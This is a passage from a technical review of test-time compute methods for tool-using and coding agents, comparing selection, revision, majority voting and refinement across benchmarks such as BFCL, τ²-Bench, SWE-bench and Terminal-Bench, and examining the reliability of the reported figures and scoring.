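| Selection, second prompt | 48.0% | 61.4% | 48.2% | 52.5% |
| Grading, first prompt | 47.3% | 60.5% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Grading, second prompt | 46.7% | 65.8% | 48.8% | 53.8% |

Revision has the highest average, but the whole gain comes from telecom. Airline and retail fell slightly, by amounts small enough to be chance; the airline drop is two fewer successes in 150 attempts. With the second prompt, grading beat revision on average and in both airline and retail. The averages give the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 114 telecom tasks. If every task counts equally, the two methods are about level with the second prompt, at 55.4 percent for grading and 55.8 percent for revision.

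Revision helped a great deal in one domain, but the results don't show that it is generally better than selection. The wording of the reviewer's prompt also changed the averages by about three to five points.

Ta and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. Violations of the written policy fell from 31 to 18 percent of failures, while needlessly wordy replies rose from 10 to 27 percent. If these shares describe the best revision set-up, policy violations fell from about 16 to 8 percent of all tasks and wordy replies rose from about 5 to 12 percent. Wrong tools and wrong arguments stayed about as common across all tasks, although their shares of the failures rose. In one airline case, the reviewer caught the generator trying to book a flight without checking for seats. A missed step like this is easy for the reviewer to describe in a sentence and for the generator to correct.

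The wordy replies probably occur because the reviewer is too critical. On the Berkeley leaderboard's single-turn tasks, the reviewer at first marked valid calls as incomplete because they came without results, which could not exist until the calls had run. This caused needless rounds in 23 percent of cases. An instruction that a call alone is a complete response reduced the rate to 8 percent.

The Berkeley results show a trade-off between making the right call and recognising when no tool fits:

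| Method | Curated: tool needed | Curated: no tool fits | Community: tool needed | Community: no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 90.9% | 84.9% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Revision, first prompt | 91.4% | 89.6% | 77.5% | 82.2% |
| Revision, second prompt | 91.5% | 84.6% | 79.3% | 76.4% |
| Selection, second prompt | 91.8% | 85.4% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Revision, GPT-5 mini with optimised prompt | 92.5% | 90.4% | 78.5% | 83.6% |

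Revision with the first prompt did much better than selection when no tool fitted. In those cases all five candidates may contain a call, leaving the selector no good option, whereas a reviewer can instruct the generator to make no call. But on the community-contributed requests, the same reviewer made results worse when a tool was needed. It seems to have made the generator less likely to call tools in general.

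The last row uses a prompt that another model rewrote after examining the reviewer's mistakes. This prompt is over four times as long as the second one and gave the best results on the curated tasks. On the community requests that needed a tool, scores were still slightly lower than without a reviewer.

### The helpfulness and harmfulness figures

For o3-mini as reviewer on the curated Berkeley tasks, Ta and colleagues report a "helpfulness" of 36.8 percent and a "harmfulness" of 11.7 percent, a ratio of about 3:1. These percentages don't fit either definition in the paper.

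The abstract defines them as the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects and the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. By the formula above, a baseline of 90.9 percent would then fall to about 84 percent, but the reported accuracy is 91.8 percent when a tool is needed and 91.0 percent when none fits. A different baseline can't explain the gap, because even a generator that was always right would drop to 88.3 percent if the reviewer made 11.7 percent of its answers wrong.

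A later section of the paper defines both figures as shares of all test cases, but that can't be right either. On its own, GPT-4o was wrong on about 9 percent of the requests that needed a tool and 15 percent of those that didn't, so the reviewer couldn't have corrected errors in 36.8 percent of all cases.

A ratio of 3:1 would mean three corrections for every new error if both are measured as shares of all cases. If corrections are instead a share of wrong answers and new errors a share of correct ones, a reviewer with that ratio would lower accuracy, because a baseline of 90.9 percent needs about 10:1 to break even. The ratio is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer helps. It may still be useful for ranking reviewers, because in the same experiment it rose from 2.1 to 2.7 to 3.1 as accuracy on requests that needed a tool rose from 89.5 to 91.0 to 91.8 percent.

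### Revision on open-ended questions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) got more consistent gains from a single round of revision in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They tested two small generators (Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges on 200 medical and 200 science questions. The judge read the question, the answer and a marking scheme, then chose one to three faults from a fixed list of eight, such as a missing part or an unsupported claim. In a separate call, it turned these faults into specific feedback without seeing the marking scheme. The generator then revised its answer, and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the result.

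Refining the chosen answer raised the average score in all eight combinations of generator, judge and subject, by 1.1 to 22.8 points out of 100. The larger judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced a bigger gain than GPT-OSS-20B every time. For comparison, choosing among four answers with the same two judges added 7.8 points on average.

These gains are probably larger than a tool-using model would get. The judge had a marking scheme that showed what kind of fault to look for, information it wouldn't have in real use. The generators were also weak. Their first answers scored about 26 to 55 points, so revision could improve them a lot and had little good work to damage. An essay earns partial credit for each point it adds, while a tool call with one wrong argument usually fails outright. Zhang and colleagues always used the revision as the final answer, so the averages can hide some good answers that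 revision made worse.

### Merging drafts with parallel-distill-refine

Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, developed a method for merging called *parallel-distill-refine*. The model writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a short text, and uses that text to write new drafts. In round $r$, for a problem $x$, it writes $M_r$ drafts from the previous round's text $C^{(r-1)}$, then condenses them with an operation $\mathcal{D}$:

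$$S^{(r)} = \{s_1, \ldots, s_{M_r}\}, \qquad C^{(r)} = \mathcal{D}(x, S^{(r)}), \qquad |C^{(r)}| \le \kappa$$

The first round starts with no condensed text, and the last produces a single answer. A typical schedule is eight drafts, then four, then one. The limit $\kappa$ keeps the context short however many drafts there are. The condensed text can be a summary of agreements, contradictions and partial results, or a few of the best drafts. It leaves out the model's private reasoning, so later rounds work only from finished solutions.

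Madaan and colleagues tested parallel-distill-refine on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They compared it with one long chain of reasoning and with sequential refinement, in which the model repeatedly improves a single draft. With about 49,000 tokens on the path to the final answer, o3-mini solved 76.9 percent of the 2024 problems with one long chain, 81.5 percent with sequential refinement and 86.7 percent with parallel-distill-refine.

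That budget leaves out the parallel drafts that aren't on the path, so it measures waiting time more than computation. When both methods used 442,000 tokens in total, sequential refinement scored 90.4 percent and parallel-distill-refine scored 90.6 percent. The parallel method's advantage in that test was speed, because only 172,000 of its tokens were on the path, while sequential refinement needed 17 consecutive rounds.

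Accuracy depended heavily on which drafts the model carried forward. It fell sharply when Madaan and colleagues passed on only wrong drafts, more so for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and rose when they passed on only correct ones. They also looked at four problems that Gemini still failed. On two of them, three of the 32 first drafts were correct. More drafts and rounds raised the success rate on one of these from 7 to 10 attempts in 16, but the other stayed at 3. The remaining two problems had no correct first drafts, and extra computation didn't help.

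Merging is also risky for tool calls because two valid sets of calls may not work when combined, whereas two mathematical drafts can each contribute a useful step. For example, one candidate might move a meeting by updating it, and another by deleting it and creating a new one. If the generator mixes the two, it may move the meeting and also create a second one.

### New coding runs guided by earlier ones

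Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, adapted the method to runs, which are too long to merge directly. Their procedure has four stages:

1. The agent makes 16 independent runs, and the model summarises each one, including what it tried and how it failed.
2. A tournament compares the summaries in pairs, with eight votes per pair, until four runs are left.
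3. The agent makes 16 new runs in clean environments, with the four summaries in its context.
4. A second tournament picks one of the new runs.

The summaries worked better than full records as material for the tournament, and comparing pairs worked better than comparing all 16 summaries at once. The table shows the share of tasks solved at each stage for three of the five models:

| Benchmark and model | First runs | Four selected runs | New runs | Final choice |
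|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 77.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 75.3% | 76.2% | 76.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | 61.4% | 65.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.0% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 59.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5% | 59.7% | 56.9% | 64.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 | 31.3% | 35.2% | 35.3% | 38.6% |

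On Terminal-Bench, the new runs by Opus, Gemini, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded less often on average than the four runs whose summaries the models had read. Refinement alone therefore added nothing there beyond the first selection. The further gain came from giving the second tournament a new pool of runs to choose from.

Selection alone accounts for most of the improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a tournament among the first 16 runs raised the score from 67.4 to 73.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 40.6 to 54.6 percent on Terminal-Bench. The full procedure reached 75.6 and 56.8 percent, about two points more on each, but it used 32 runs. The 16 additional runs were shorter, averaging 25 steps instead of 49 on SWE-bench Verified, so together they took about as many steps as eight of the first runs. A fairer test of refinement would compare the full procedure with a tournament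 among about 24 independent runs.

Both the number of summaries and how they were chosen affected the results. In a trial on 100 SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet's average rose from 69.9 to 70.9 percent when each new run received one summary of an earlier attempt, to 75.1 percent with four random summaries and to 78.1 percent with four selected ones. A single summary helped little, perhaps because the agent needs another attempt for comparison to identify what went wrong.

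Kim and colleagues also found that Opus solved 99.2 percent of its new attempts when all four selected runs had been correct, and 0.1 percent when none had. They take this as strong evidence that good context leads to good results, but much of the difference must come from the tasks themselves, since a task on which all four runs succeed is usually easy. The trial on the same 100 tasks is better evidence for the effect of context.

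Refinement also made the runs more alike. For Opus on SWE-bench Verified, the number of tasks that all 16 runs solved rose from 209 to 350, but the number that none solved also rose, from 73 to 94. *Coverage*, the share of tasks that at least one run solves, therefore fell from 85.4 to 81.2 percent. If the first tournament keeps only failed runs, their summaries can lead all the new runs to the same mistake. Keeping the best original run in the final tournament would protect some of the solutions that refinement loses. With refinement, Opus did solve a few tasks that all its first runs had failed, five on Terminal-Bench and one on SWE-bench.

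### Refining or drawing more candidates

More sampling helps when the generator sometimes gets the answer right and a selector can recognise it, while refinement is better when the generator keeps making the same mistake and feedback can identify it. Suppose each candidate has a 2 percent chance of being correct. Eight independent candidates then include a correct one about 15 percent of the time. If an error message identifies the fault and the generator can fix it 80 percent of the time, one repair is far more likely to produce a correct answer than seven extra samples.

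A validator that requires a time zone in `start` causes this kind of failure, because it rejects every candidate that follows the schema's example. One error message that mentions the time zone would help fix all of them, if the generator can find the right zone in the conversation.

A critic's feedback is less dependable than an error message because the critic may be wrong. According to *CAST*, a 2026 paper on training critics for tool-using agents, even frontier models struggle to explain why an action may be wrong, especially in long runs with detailed policies. Asking for a revision without new evidence is riskier still when the candidate has passed every check. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) also concluded that knowing when to revise is important. A sensible rule is to revise the winner only after a specific error or a failed criterion.

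No single approach does best in every equal-budget comparison. Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) found that revising outputs with scores and written feedback beat best-of-n, particularly when computation was fixed. Their tasks included writing database queries and turning sketches into web pages. *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling* (Daruki, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that for search agents, sequential methods tend to explore too little and use tools superficially, while parallel methods waste money on repeated tool calls.

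*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared one long agent session with several shorter, independent ones, and found that larger budgets favour more parallel sessions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, combined the two approaches by running many small teams of cooperating agents and keeping the best team's result. With 100 agents, teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 long tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks that included that comparison. The method needs a verifier that can score every attempt, which is easier to build for formal proofs than for customer refunds.

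## How much does selection improve single tool calls and short dialogues?

Selection improves single tool calls most when the generator is small. Large generators gain a few points at most, and selection has lowered some models' scores on multi-turn tasks.

### IBM's best-of-32 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests with IBM's ToolRM reward models. For each request, a generator wrote 32 candidates and ToolRM picked one. The baselines were *greedy decoding*, in which the generator writes one answer by taking the most likely token at every step, and *majority voting*, in which the program returns the most common of the generator's 32 answers. The generators were general-purpose Qwen3 models and xLAM-2 models, which Salesforce fine-tuned for tool use.

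Five of the test sets used exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if every tool name and argument value matches the reference. Selection with the 14-billion-parameter ToolRM raised Qwen3-0.6B's average score on these five sets from 39.5 to 64.4 percent, slightly above the 63.8 percent that Qwen3-32B, a generator over 50 times larger, scored with greedy decoding. Qwen3-8B rose from about 63.7 to 70.5 percent, while xLAM-2-32B gained only 2.1 points.

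The comparison between the 0.6B and 32B models slightly overstates the benefit of selection, because Qwen3-32B is a weak baseline here. Qwen3-8B already matched it on these tests with a single greedy answer.

On the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL), a single call must match an accepted answer in structure and values. The leaderboard scores multi-turn tasks by the final state of a simulated system and the tools' responses. The table gives the greedy score, then the score with ToolRM-14B.

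| Generator | Curated single-turn requests | Community single-turn requests | Multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.2 → 89.8% | 71.4 → 80.0% | 10.3 → 14.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.7 → 91.5% | 80.3 → 83.6% | 17.8 → 22.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.9 → 92.2% | 80.1 → 83.0% | 26.4 → 31.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.3 → 92.1% | 82.2 → 83.6% | 33.8 → 34.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3 → 92.3% | 82.8 → 84.2% | 38.3 → 39.6% |
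| xLAM-2-1B | 69.0 → 75.5% | 54.8 → 60.9% | 35.1 → 34.3% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 83.1 → 84.8% | 63.0 → 65.5% | 52.8 → 51.6% |
| xLAM-2-8B | 84.3 → 87.7% | 67.8 → 72.5% | 67.0 → 61.6% |
| xLAM-2-32B | 89.4 → 90.3% | 75.4 → 77.4% | 65.3 → 63.3% |

Selection improved every generator on single-turn requests. But Qwen3-1.7B with a 14B selector did only about as well as Qwen3-14B answering once, scoring 89.8 against 89.3 percent on curated requests and 80.0 against 82.2 percent on community ones. A developer who can run a 14B selector can also run a 14B generator. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) similarly found that a second model could correct a weaker one, but its comparisons did not establish an advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

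### Losses in multi-turn tasks

All four xLAM-2 models did worse on multi-turn tasks with selection. xLAM-2-8B solved 43 fewer of the benchmark's 800 multi-turn tasks. With the 7B version of ToolRM, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B also fell, by 1.3 and 3.0 points. The smallest multi-turn changes, both gains and losses, come to about a dozen tasks or fewer and could be chance. xLAM-2-8B's overall score on the leaderboard still rose from 71.1 to 72.5 percent, because its gains on single calls outweighed the multi-turn loss.

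Agarwal and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across benchmarks and model families, and they don't explain the multi-turn losses. One possible cause, which their error analysis supports, is that ToolRM is biased toward candidates that call a tool. On single-turn requests that no available tool suited, errors rose from 185 to 210 after selection. Two of the four kinds of multi-turn task withhold a tool or a detail that the model needs, so the model should at first make no call. A selector with this bias would do badly on those tasks, but the published scores don't separate the four kinds.

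The sampled candidates may also be worse than the greedy answer. ToolRM chose only among sampled candidates, and without the score of a randomly chosen candidate, we can't tell how much sampling lowered accuracy. Lin and colleagues suggest this explanation for losses in their tests, since one small sampling error can ruin a whole call.

A small drop in success per step would be enough to lower a model's task success from 67.0 to 61.6 percent. If a task needs ten independent steps to succeed, success per step only has to fall from 96.1 to 95.3 percent. Ten steps is about the average for runs on BFCL tasks in *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,000 runs by tool-using models in which people labelled every step.

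Finally, the selector may track the state of a dialogue poorly. ToolRM's multi-turn training examples all came from one dataset of conversations about everyday services, and Agarwal and colleagues list training on tool and environment state as future work.

General-purpose models struggle to judge individual steps accurately. Fan and colleagues asked 20 models to label steps as correct, neutral or wrong. On the BFCL runs, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking agreed with the human labels 81.8 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 without thinking agreed 71.6 percent of the time. Based on the benchmark's step counts, calling every step correct would score about 77 percent, and only three of the 20 models beat that. ToolRM was not one of the 20, so this is indirect evidence about it.

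The multi-turn gains also need some caution, because baselines depend on the set-up. IBM reported a greedy score of 26.4 percent for Qwen3-8B, and *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) reported a baseline of 26.0 percent. *TIER* (2026), which extended the context window for the benchmark's long tasks, reported 33.4 percent for the same model, higher than the 31.5 percent that IBM reached with 32 candidates and a reward model.

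### Which errors selection removes

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the single-turn errors of Qwen3-1.7B before and after selection with ToolRM-14B:

| Error | Greedy answer | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter value | 321 | 231 |
| Wrong response when no tool fits | 185 | 210 |
| Malformed syntax | 86 | 34 |
| Wrong function name | 62 | 39 |
| Missing optional parameter | 36 | 26 |
| Wrong parameter type | 31 | 24 |
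| Wrong number of calls | 21 | 9 |
| Total | 742 | 573 |

Errors fell by 23 percent overall, and by 35 percent excluding requests that no tool suited. About a third of the net improvement came from fewer syntax and type errors, most of which a schema check could have caught with very little computation. Even with 32 candidates to choose from, the selector returned malformed output 34 times. Filtering out malformed candidates first would have prevented this whenever a well-formed one existed.

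Wrong values and unsuitable tools make up 77 percent of the remaining errors. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) gives an example of an unsuitable tool, in which a model asked to "find out about traffic laws in Texas" called `lawsuit_search`, which sounds close to the request. ToolRM may have been trained on too few such cases, which made up only a small part of its training data.

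The totals are also net figures. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* recommends counting *rescues*, where a wrong answer becomes right, separately from *regressions*, where a right answer becomes wrong. A drop of 169 errors could mean 169 rescues and no regressions, or 269 rescues and 100 regressions. A developer replacing a system already in use would want to know both counts, because users notice when a request that used to work stops working.

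### Majority voting

Majority voting needs no selector. The program parses each call, puts the arguments in a standard order and counts identical calls. Suppose three of eight candidates correctly move the meeting to Thursday, two move it to Friday, and the other three each do something different. Thursday wins with three votes, even though five candidates are wrong.

Voting works when correct answers coincide and wrong ones are scattered. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) illustrates this with a vote among nine answers drawn at random from 20 stored ones, of which eight are right and 12 wrong. The vote is right 20.5 percent of the time if the wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8 percent of the time if they are all different. The generator's accuracy is 40 percent in both cases, so accuracy alone can't predict whether voting will help.

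Short tool calls suit voting because there are few ways to write a correct one, whereas free text can say the same thing in many ways. Suppose `find_events` returned two meetings with Dana. Five of eight candidates ask the user which one to move, each in different words, and two guess the same meeting. Counting identical outputs gives the guess two votes and each question one, so the guess wins. The program could count all messages to the user as one group, but it would need a model to tell whether they ask the same thing. An email tool has the same problem inside the call, since two drafts of a message will rarely be identical.

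Voting also can't correct a mistake that is the generator's most probable answer, because the vote settles on that answer as the pool grows. For a short call, greedy decoding usually finds the same answer with one-eighth or one-thirty-second of the computation. Voting can help more when the model reasons before it writes the call, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same call and the vote adds them up.

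### Results for ToolPRM and the second ToolRM

Lin and colleagues compared voting, best-of-n and their own method on three sizes of Hammer2.1, a family of models fine-tuned for function calling. Best-of-n used a reward model that scored whole answers, unlike ToolPRM, which scores each call part by part. These are the average scores on four kinds of single-turn BFCL task:

| Method | Hammer2.1-7B | Hammer2.1-3B | Hammer2.1-1.5B |
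|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 88.7% | 86.9% | 82.8% |
| Majority voting | 88.3% | 86.1% | 83.4% |
| Best-of-n, whole answers | 87.4% | 86.0% | 83.9% |
| ToolPRM | 89.5% | 88.9% | 85.6% |

Voting and ordinary best-of-n helped only the smallest model. On ToolAlpaca, which Lin and colleagues scored with partial credit, the 3B model's score fell from 71.6 to 67.1 with voting and to 68.7 with best-of-n. ToolPRM improved every average score, by about one to three points on BFCL and 0.4 to 3.6 points on ToolAlpaca.

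Most of the 3B model's gain on BFCL came from requests that need several calls to different tools. Its score on these rose from 81.5 to 88.0 percent (13 more of the 200 tasks), while its score on simple requests fell by about a point. Checking a call piece by piece seems most useful when there are many pieces to get wrong. ToolPRM had an advantage here because the 3B and 7B Hammer models also generated the answers in its training data. It might do less well with a model whose answers it wasn't trained on.

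It isn't clear why choosing among whole answers helped all of IBM's generators on single calls but only one of these three. Starting scores don't explain the difference, since Qwen3-8B started at about the same level as Hammer2.1-7B and gained 3.3 points. The selectors are a more likely reason, since IBM's had 7 or 14 billion parameters and the one that scored whole Hammer answers had 3 billion. That smaller model's near-perfect accuracy on its own test answers was evidently a poor predictor of the gain from selection.

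Li and colleagues tested the other model called ToolRM, which writes an evaluation before choosing, on 823 tasks from ACEBench. The generator, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, wrote up to 16 candidates at a temperature of 1.0. Selecting from 16 candidates scored 3.2 points higher than a single answer, or about 26 tasks. Selection with the same judge before training gained 1.9 points, so training added only 1.3.

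The judge's criticism improved scores more than its selections did. When the generator revised a single answer using ToolRM's comments, it scored 11.4 points higher than without a critic. With the untrained judge as critic, the gain was 9.4 points. A 4B generator evidently makes many mistakes that it often repeats across samples but can fix once another model points them out.

### Newer generators

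The experiments so far used generators from 2025 or earlier, and most were small. The exception is GPT-4o, a larger but older model, whose score on curated BFCL requests that need a tool rose by only 0.9 points when Ta and colleagues had it choose from five candidates. Weaker generators also gained more in most studies from 2026. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) tests a method that splits up a long tool list, checks the resulting calls and retries. The smallest Qwen2.5 models gained the most, with Qwen2.5-1.5B improving by 25.1 points when the list included many irrelevant tools.

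Fan and colleagues also tested newer judges on GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant answers by searching the web and reading files. Each pool had eight runs. The judge first selected the runs it rated as successful, then chose among them by how many of their steps it rated as correct.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct as judge | 43.4% |
| Majority voting | 49.1% |
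| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking as judge | 64.2% |
| Oracle selection | 77.4% |

The published table lists these models as generators, but it gives one voting score and one oracle score for all of them, so they apparently judged the same pool. A strong judge beat the vote by a wide margin, and a weak one did worse than the vote. But the test probably had only 53 questions, since every score is a multiple of 1/53. DeepSeek's lead over Gemini would then be three questions, and its lead over the vote would be eight.

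Voting helped even less in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), where taking the majority of three runs added 0 to 2 points. Agreement between runs was more useful for deciding whether to answer. When agents answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, which still answered 54 to 62 percent of the questions. A calendar assistant could similarly check with the user before moving anything when its runs disagree.

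### Does exact matching measure what users gain?

Exact matching can mark a good call as wrong. Ta and colleagues describe a weather request for which the judge preferred a call with the city's full name and an explicit temperature unit. That call would satisfy a user, but exact matching could count it as an error if the reference answer has a shorter name or no unit.

This would normally make selection look less useful than it is. Let $a$ be the true accuracy, $s$ the share of good answers that the scoring passes, and $f$ the share of bad answers that it passes. The measured accuracy is

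$$as + (1-a)f$$

so a true gain of $\Delta a$ appears as $\Delta a\,(s-f)$. With an $s$ of 0.85 and an $f$ of 0.03, a real improvement of 10 points looks like 8.2.

The formula assumes that scoring errors are independent of the selector's choices. That may be false for IBM's ToolRM, which was trained on labels from exact matching. Suppose that one request in ten has two equally good answers, such as "New York" and "New York, NY", and that the generator writes the reference's version half the time. A selector that has learned which version the references usually use could raise the score by up to five points without improving the answers.

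IBM's results offer some evidence of this. On the five exact-match test sets, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-parameter xLAM-2 model all scored about 64 percent with greedy decoding. It would be surprising if models four to nine times larger than Qwen3-8B were really no better at calling tools. Differences of convention probably account for some of the remaining failures, and perhaps for part of the seven points that selection added to Qwen3-8B. Checking this would require reading the answers that selection changed.

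*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) found many doubtful verdicts on newer benchmarks too, by comparing official scores with expert reviews of complete runs. The experts disagreed with 40 of 200 verdicts on BFCL v4. In a sample of 50 multi-turn tasks, 20 of the 25 official failures were mismatches in the simulated system's state. Some of these were real omissions by the model, while others involved only punctuation or details that the user hadn't asked about.

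In the τ²-Bench retail tasks, Vaghasiya and colleagues found eight good runs that the benchmark had failed and three bad ones that it had passed. In one of the three, a user wanted to return two orders and the agent handed the conversation to a human without returning anything. The run passed because the expected database was also unchanged.

The BFCL figure needs confirmation from another group. *Forethought* (2026), which presents a reasoning system and corrects BFCL scores in a similar way, also reports three annotators and about 89 hours of work, so both papers may draw on the same review. It explicitly does not claim that the annotators were independent of the system's development. *Switchcraft* (2026), from a different team, describes faulty labels in another benchmark, ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversational tasks. Wrong reference calls there caused correct calls to be counted as errors.

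These doubts matter most when scores are high. With ToolRM-14B as the selector, the five Qwen3 generators from 1.7B to 32B all scored between 89.8 and 92.3 percent on curated requests, despite their difference in size. Either the selector's ability to recognise correct calls or the quality of the labels may be limiting the scores. In either case, a one-point difference between two selectors at that level means little.

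Other parts of the benchmark leave more room for improvement. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested 14 models on 309 single-turn tasks from BFCL v4, and they averaged 78.6 percent with ordinary JSON calls. When the model had to pick one tool from several, the average was 95.4 percent on curated requests and 73.1 percent on community ones. General-purpose models have the most room for improvement on multi-turn tasks, since Qwen3-32B still failed about 60 percent of them after selection from 32 candidates.

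## Should selection happen at every turn or once the task is finished?

Selecting at every turn suits an agent that has only one environment to work in, such as a user's own computer, while selecting once at the end suits tasks that the agent can repeat in separate copies of the environment. Where a developer can do both, the combination has usually scored higher than either method alone.

### What the selector has to judge

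Whole-run selection needs n environments, but the selector can see which commands failed, what the tests printed and what state the work ended in.

Per-turn selection needs only one environment, but the selector has to judge each action before its effects are known. For example, a command that installs a package may look harmless but replace a library that the rest of the project needs. However, a good early choice gives all later candidate pools a better starting point.

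Suppose a task takes 40 turns and a single mistake ruins it. A generator that errs on 2 percent of turns succeeds 45 percent of the time. If per-turn selection halves the error rate, success rises to 67 percent. If the generator instead completes four runs, at least one is correct 91 percent of the time, and a selector with a recovery of 50 percent would pick a correct run 68 percent of the time. The two designs can perform about equally well, but the selector needs different skills in each.

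Neither per-turn nor whole-run selection has to return to an earlier point in a task, as other search methods do to try a different continuation. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) explains why returning is difficult for coding agents. It calls an environment *non-serializable* if software can't save its state at an arbitrary moment and restore it later, and it includes Docker containers, a common kind of sandbox, in this group. A tool for saving running containers exists, but it doesn't reliably preserve the memory that programs share or the links between background processes. Repeating all the earlier commands in a fresh container is slow, and it may lead to a different state because timing and outside systems vary.

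### The policy-improvement argument

Bhandari and colleagues use a result from reinforcement learning to work out when per-turn selection helps. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that produces the next action in a given state. Here the state is the whole record of the task so far. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the chance that the generator, working alone, solves the task from state $s$. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be its chance if it takes action $a$ next and then carries on alone. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

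$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

In the meeting example, suppose the assistant would succeed 60 percent of the time from the current turn. If the correct update raises the chance of success to 98 percent, its advantage is +0.38. Moving the meeting to Friday might leave a 10 percent chance, since the assistant could still notice the mistake and fix it, so the advantage is −0.50. The average advantage of the generator's actions is zero, because $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions it would take.

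Now let $\pi_n$ be the policy that results when a selector picks from n candidates at each turn, and let $J$ be a policy's success rate. For a task of $T$ turns that ends in success or failure,

$$J(\pi_n) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^\pi(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where the average runs over the states and actions that occur with the selector in place. Bhandari and colleagues prove a version in which later rewards count for less. Each advantage is the expected change in the chance of success from one choice, so the sum over a run is the total change. Over 40 turns, an average advantage of a fifth of a percentage point adds 8 points to the success rate.

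Per-turn selection therefore does no harm as long as the chosen actions have a non-negative advantage on average over the states the agent visits. The selector can choose badly at some turns if better choices at others make up for it. But a consistent bias, such as a preference for calling a tool when none is needed, can make the average negative.

The average advantage in a state is also a gain minus an error:

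$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_n}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right] = g_n(s) - \epsilon_n(s)$$

The gain $g_n$ is how far the best candidate in the pool exceeds a typical action, and the error $\epsilon_n$ is how much the selector loses by missing the best one. Suppose half of the generator's actions leave a 70 percent chance of success and half leave 50 percent. The best of four candidates then gives a 68.75 percent chance of success on average, a gain of 8.75 points over the typical 60. If the selector picks a good action in 80 percent of the pools that contain both kinds, it loses 3.5 points of that gain and keeps 5.25. A random selector loses all 8.75 points and averages 60 percent, the same as taking a single action from the generator.

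It's hard to check whether a real selector meets the argument's condition. Measuring $Q$ directly would mean finishing the task many times from every candidate, which requires the copies that per-turn selection is supposed to avoid.

$Q$ also depends on the generator. A strong selector may choose the first step of a clever plan that a weak generator can't complete, and that step can have a negative advantage even though an expert would approve of it. Zainullina and colleagues deal with this by training a *critic*, a model that estimates $Q$. They trained it on 80,000 runs by successive versions of their own generator, with each run labelled as solved or unsolved. Instead of training a critic, Bhandari and colleagues ask a general-purpose model which action is most likely to make real progress.

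### Results with a stronger selector

Bhandari and colleagues tested two generators on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with four attempts per task. Each selector saw all the candidates in one list, without the generator's reasoning. The separate rows below are calculated from their counts of successful attempts.

| Generator | Selector | No selection | Four candidates | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
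| K2-Horizon-375B | Kimi K3 | 73.3% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | Average | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Kimi K3 | 47.5% | 53.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 47.5% | 52.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Average | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

Selection helped in all four pairings. Increasing the number of candidates from four to eight raised the score only when Kimi K3 chose among Qwen3.6's candidates, and lowered it slightly in the other three pairings. With two candidates, results were about the same as without selection.

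Both selectors are stronger models than the generators whose outputs they chose from. Kimi K3 scores about 88 percent on this benchmark in public results. The paper gives DeepSeek's score as 82 percent in one place and 90 percent in another, but both figures are higher than any result in the table. The Kimi K3 and DeepSeek scores come from a different agent program, though Bhandari and colleagues don't expect that to matter much. A developer with access to Kimi K3 would probably solve more tasks by using it as the generator.

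The two generators improved for different reasons. With eight candidates, Qwen3.6's wrong submissions fell from 44.9 to 34.6 percent of attempts. K2-Horizon still submitted wrong answers in roughly 20 percent of attempts, about as often as before, but it ran out of context less often, which accounts for 3.1 of the 4.6 points it gained with four candidates. Another 1.2 points came from fewer failures in the category covering crashed sandboxes and timeouts in the scoring software. Some of that could be luck, although shorter runs may give a sandbox less time to crash.

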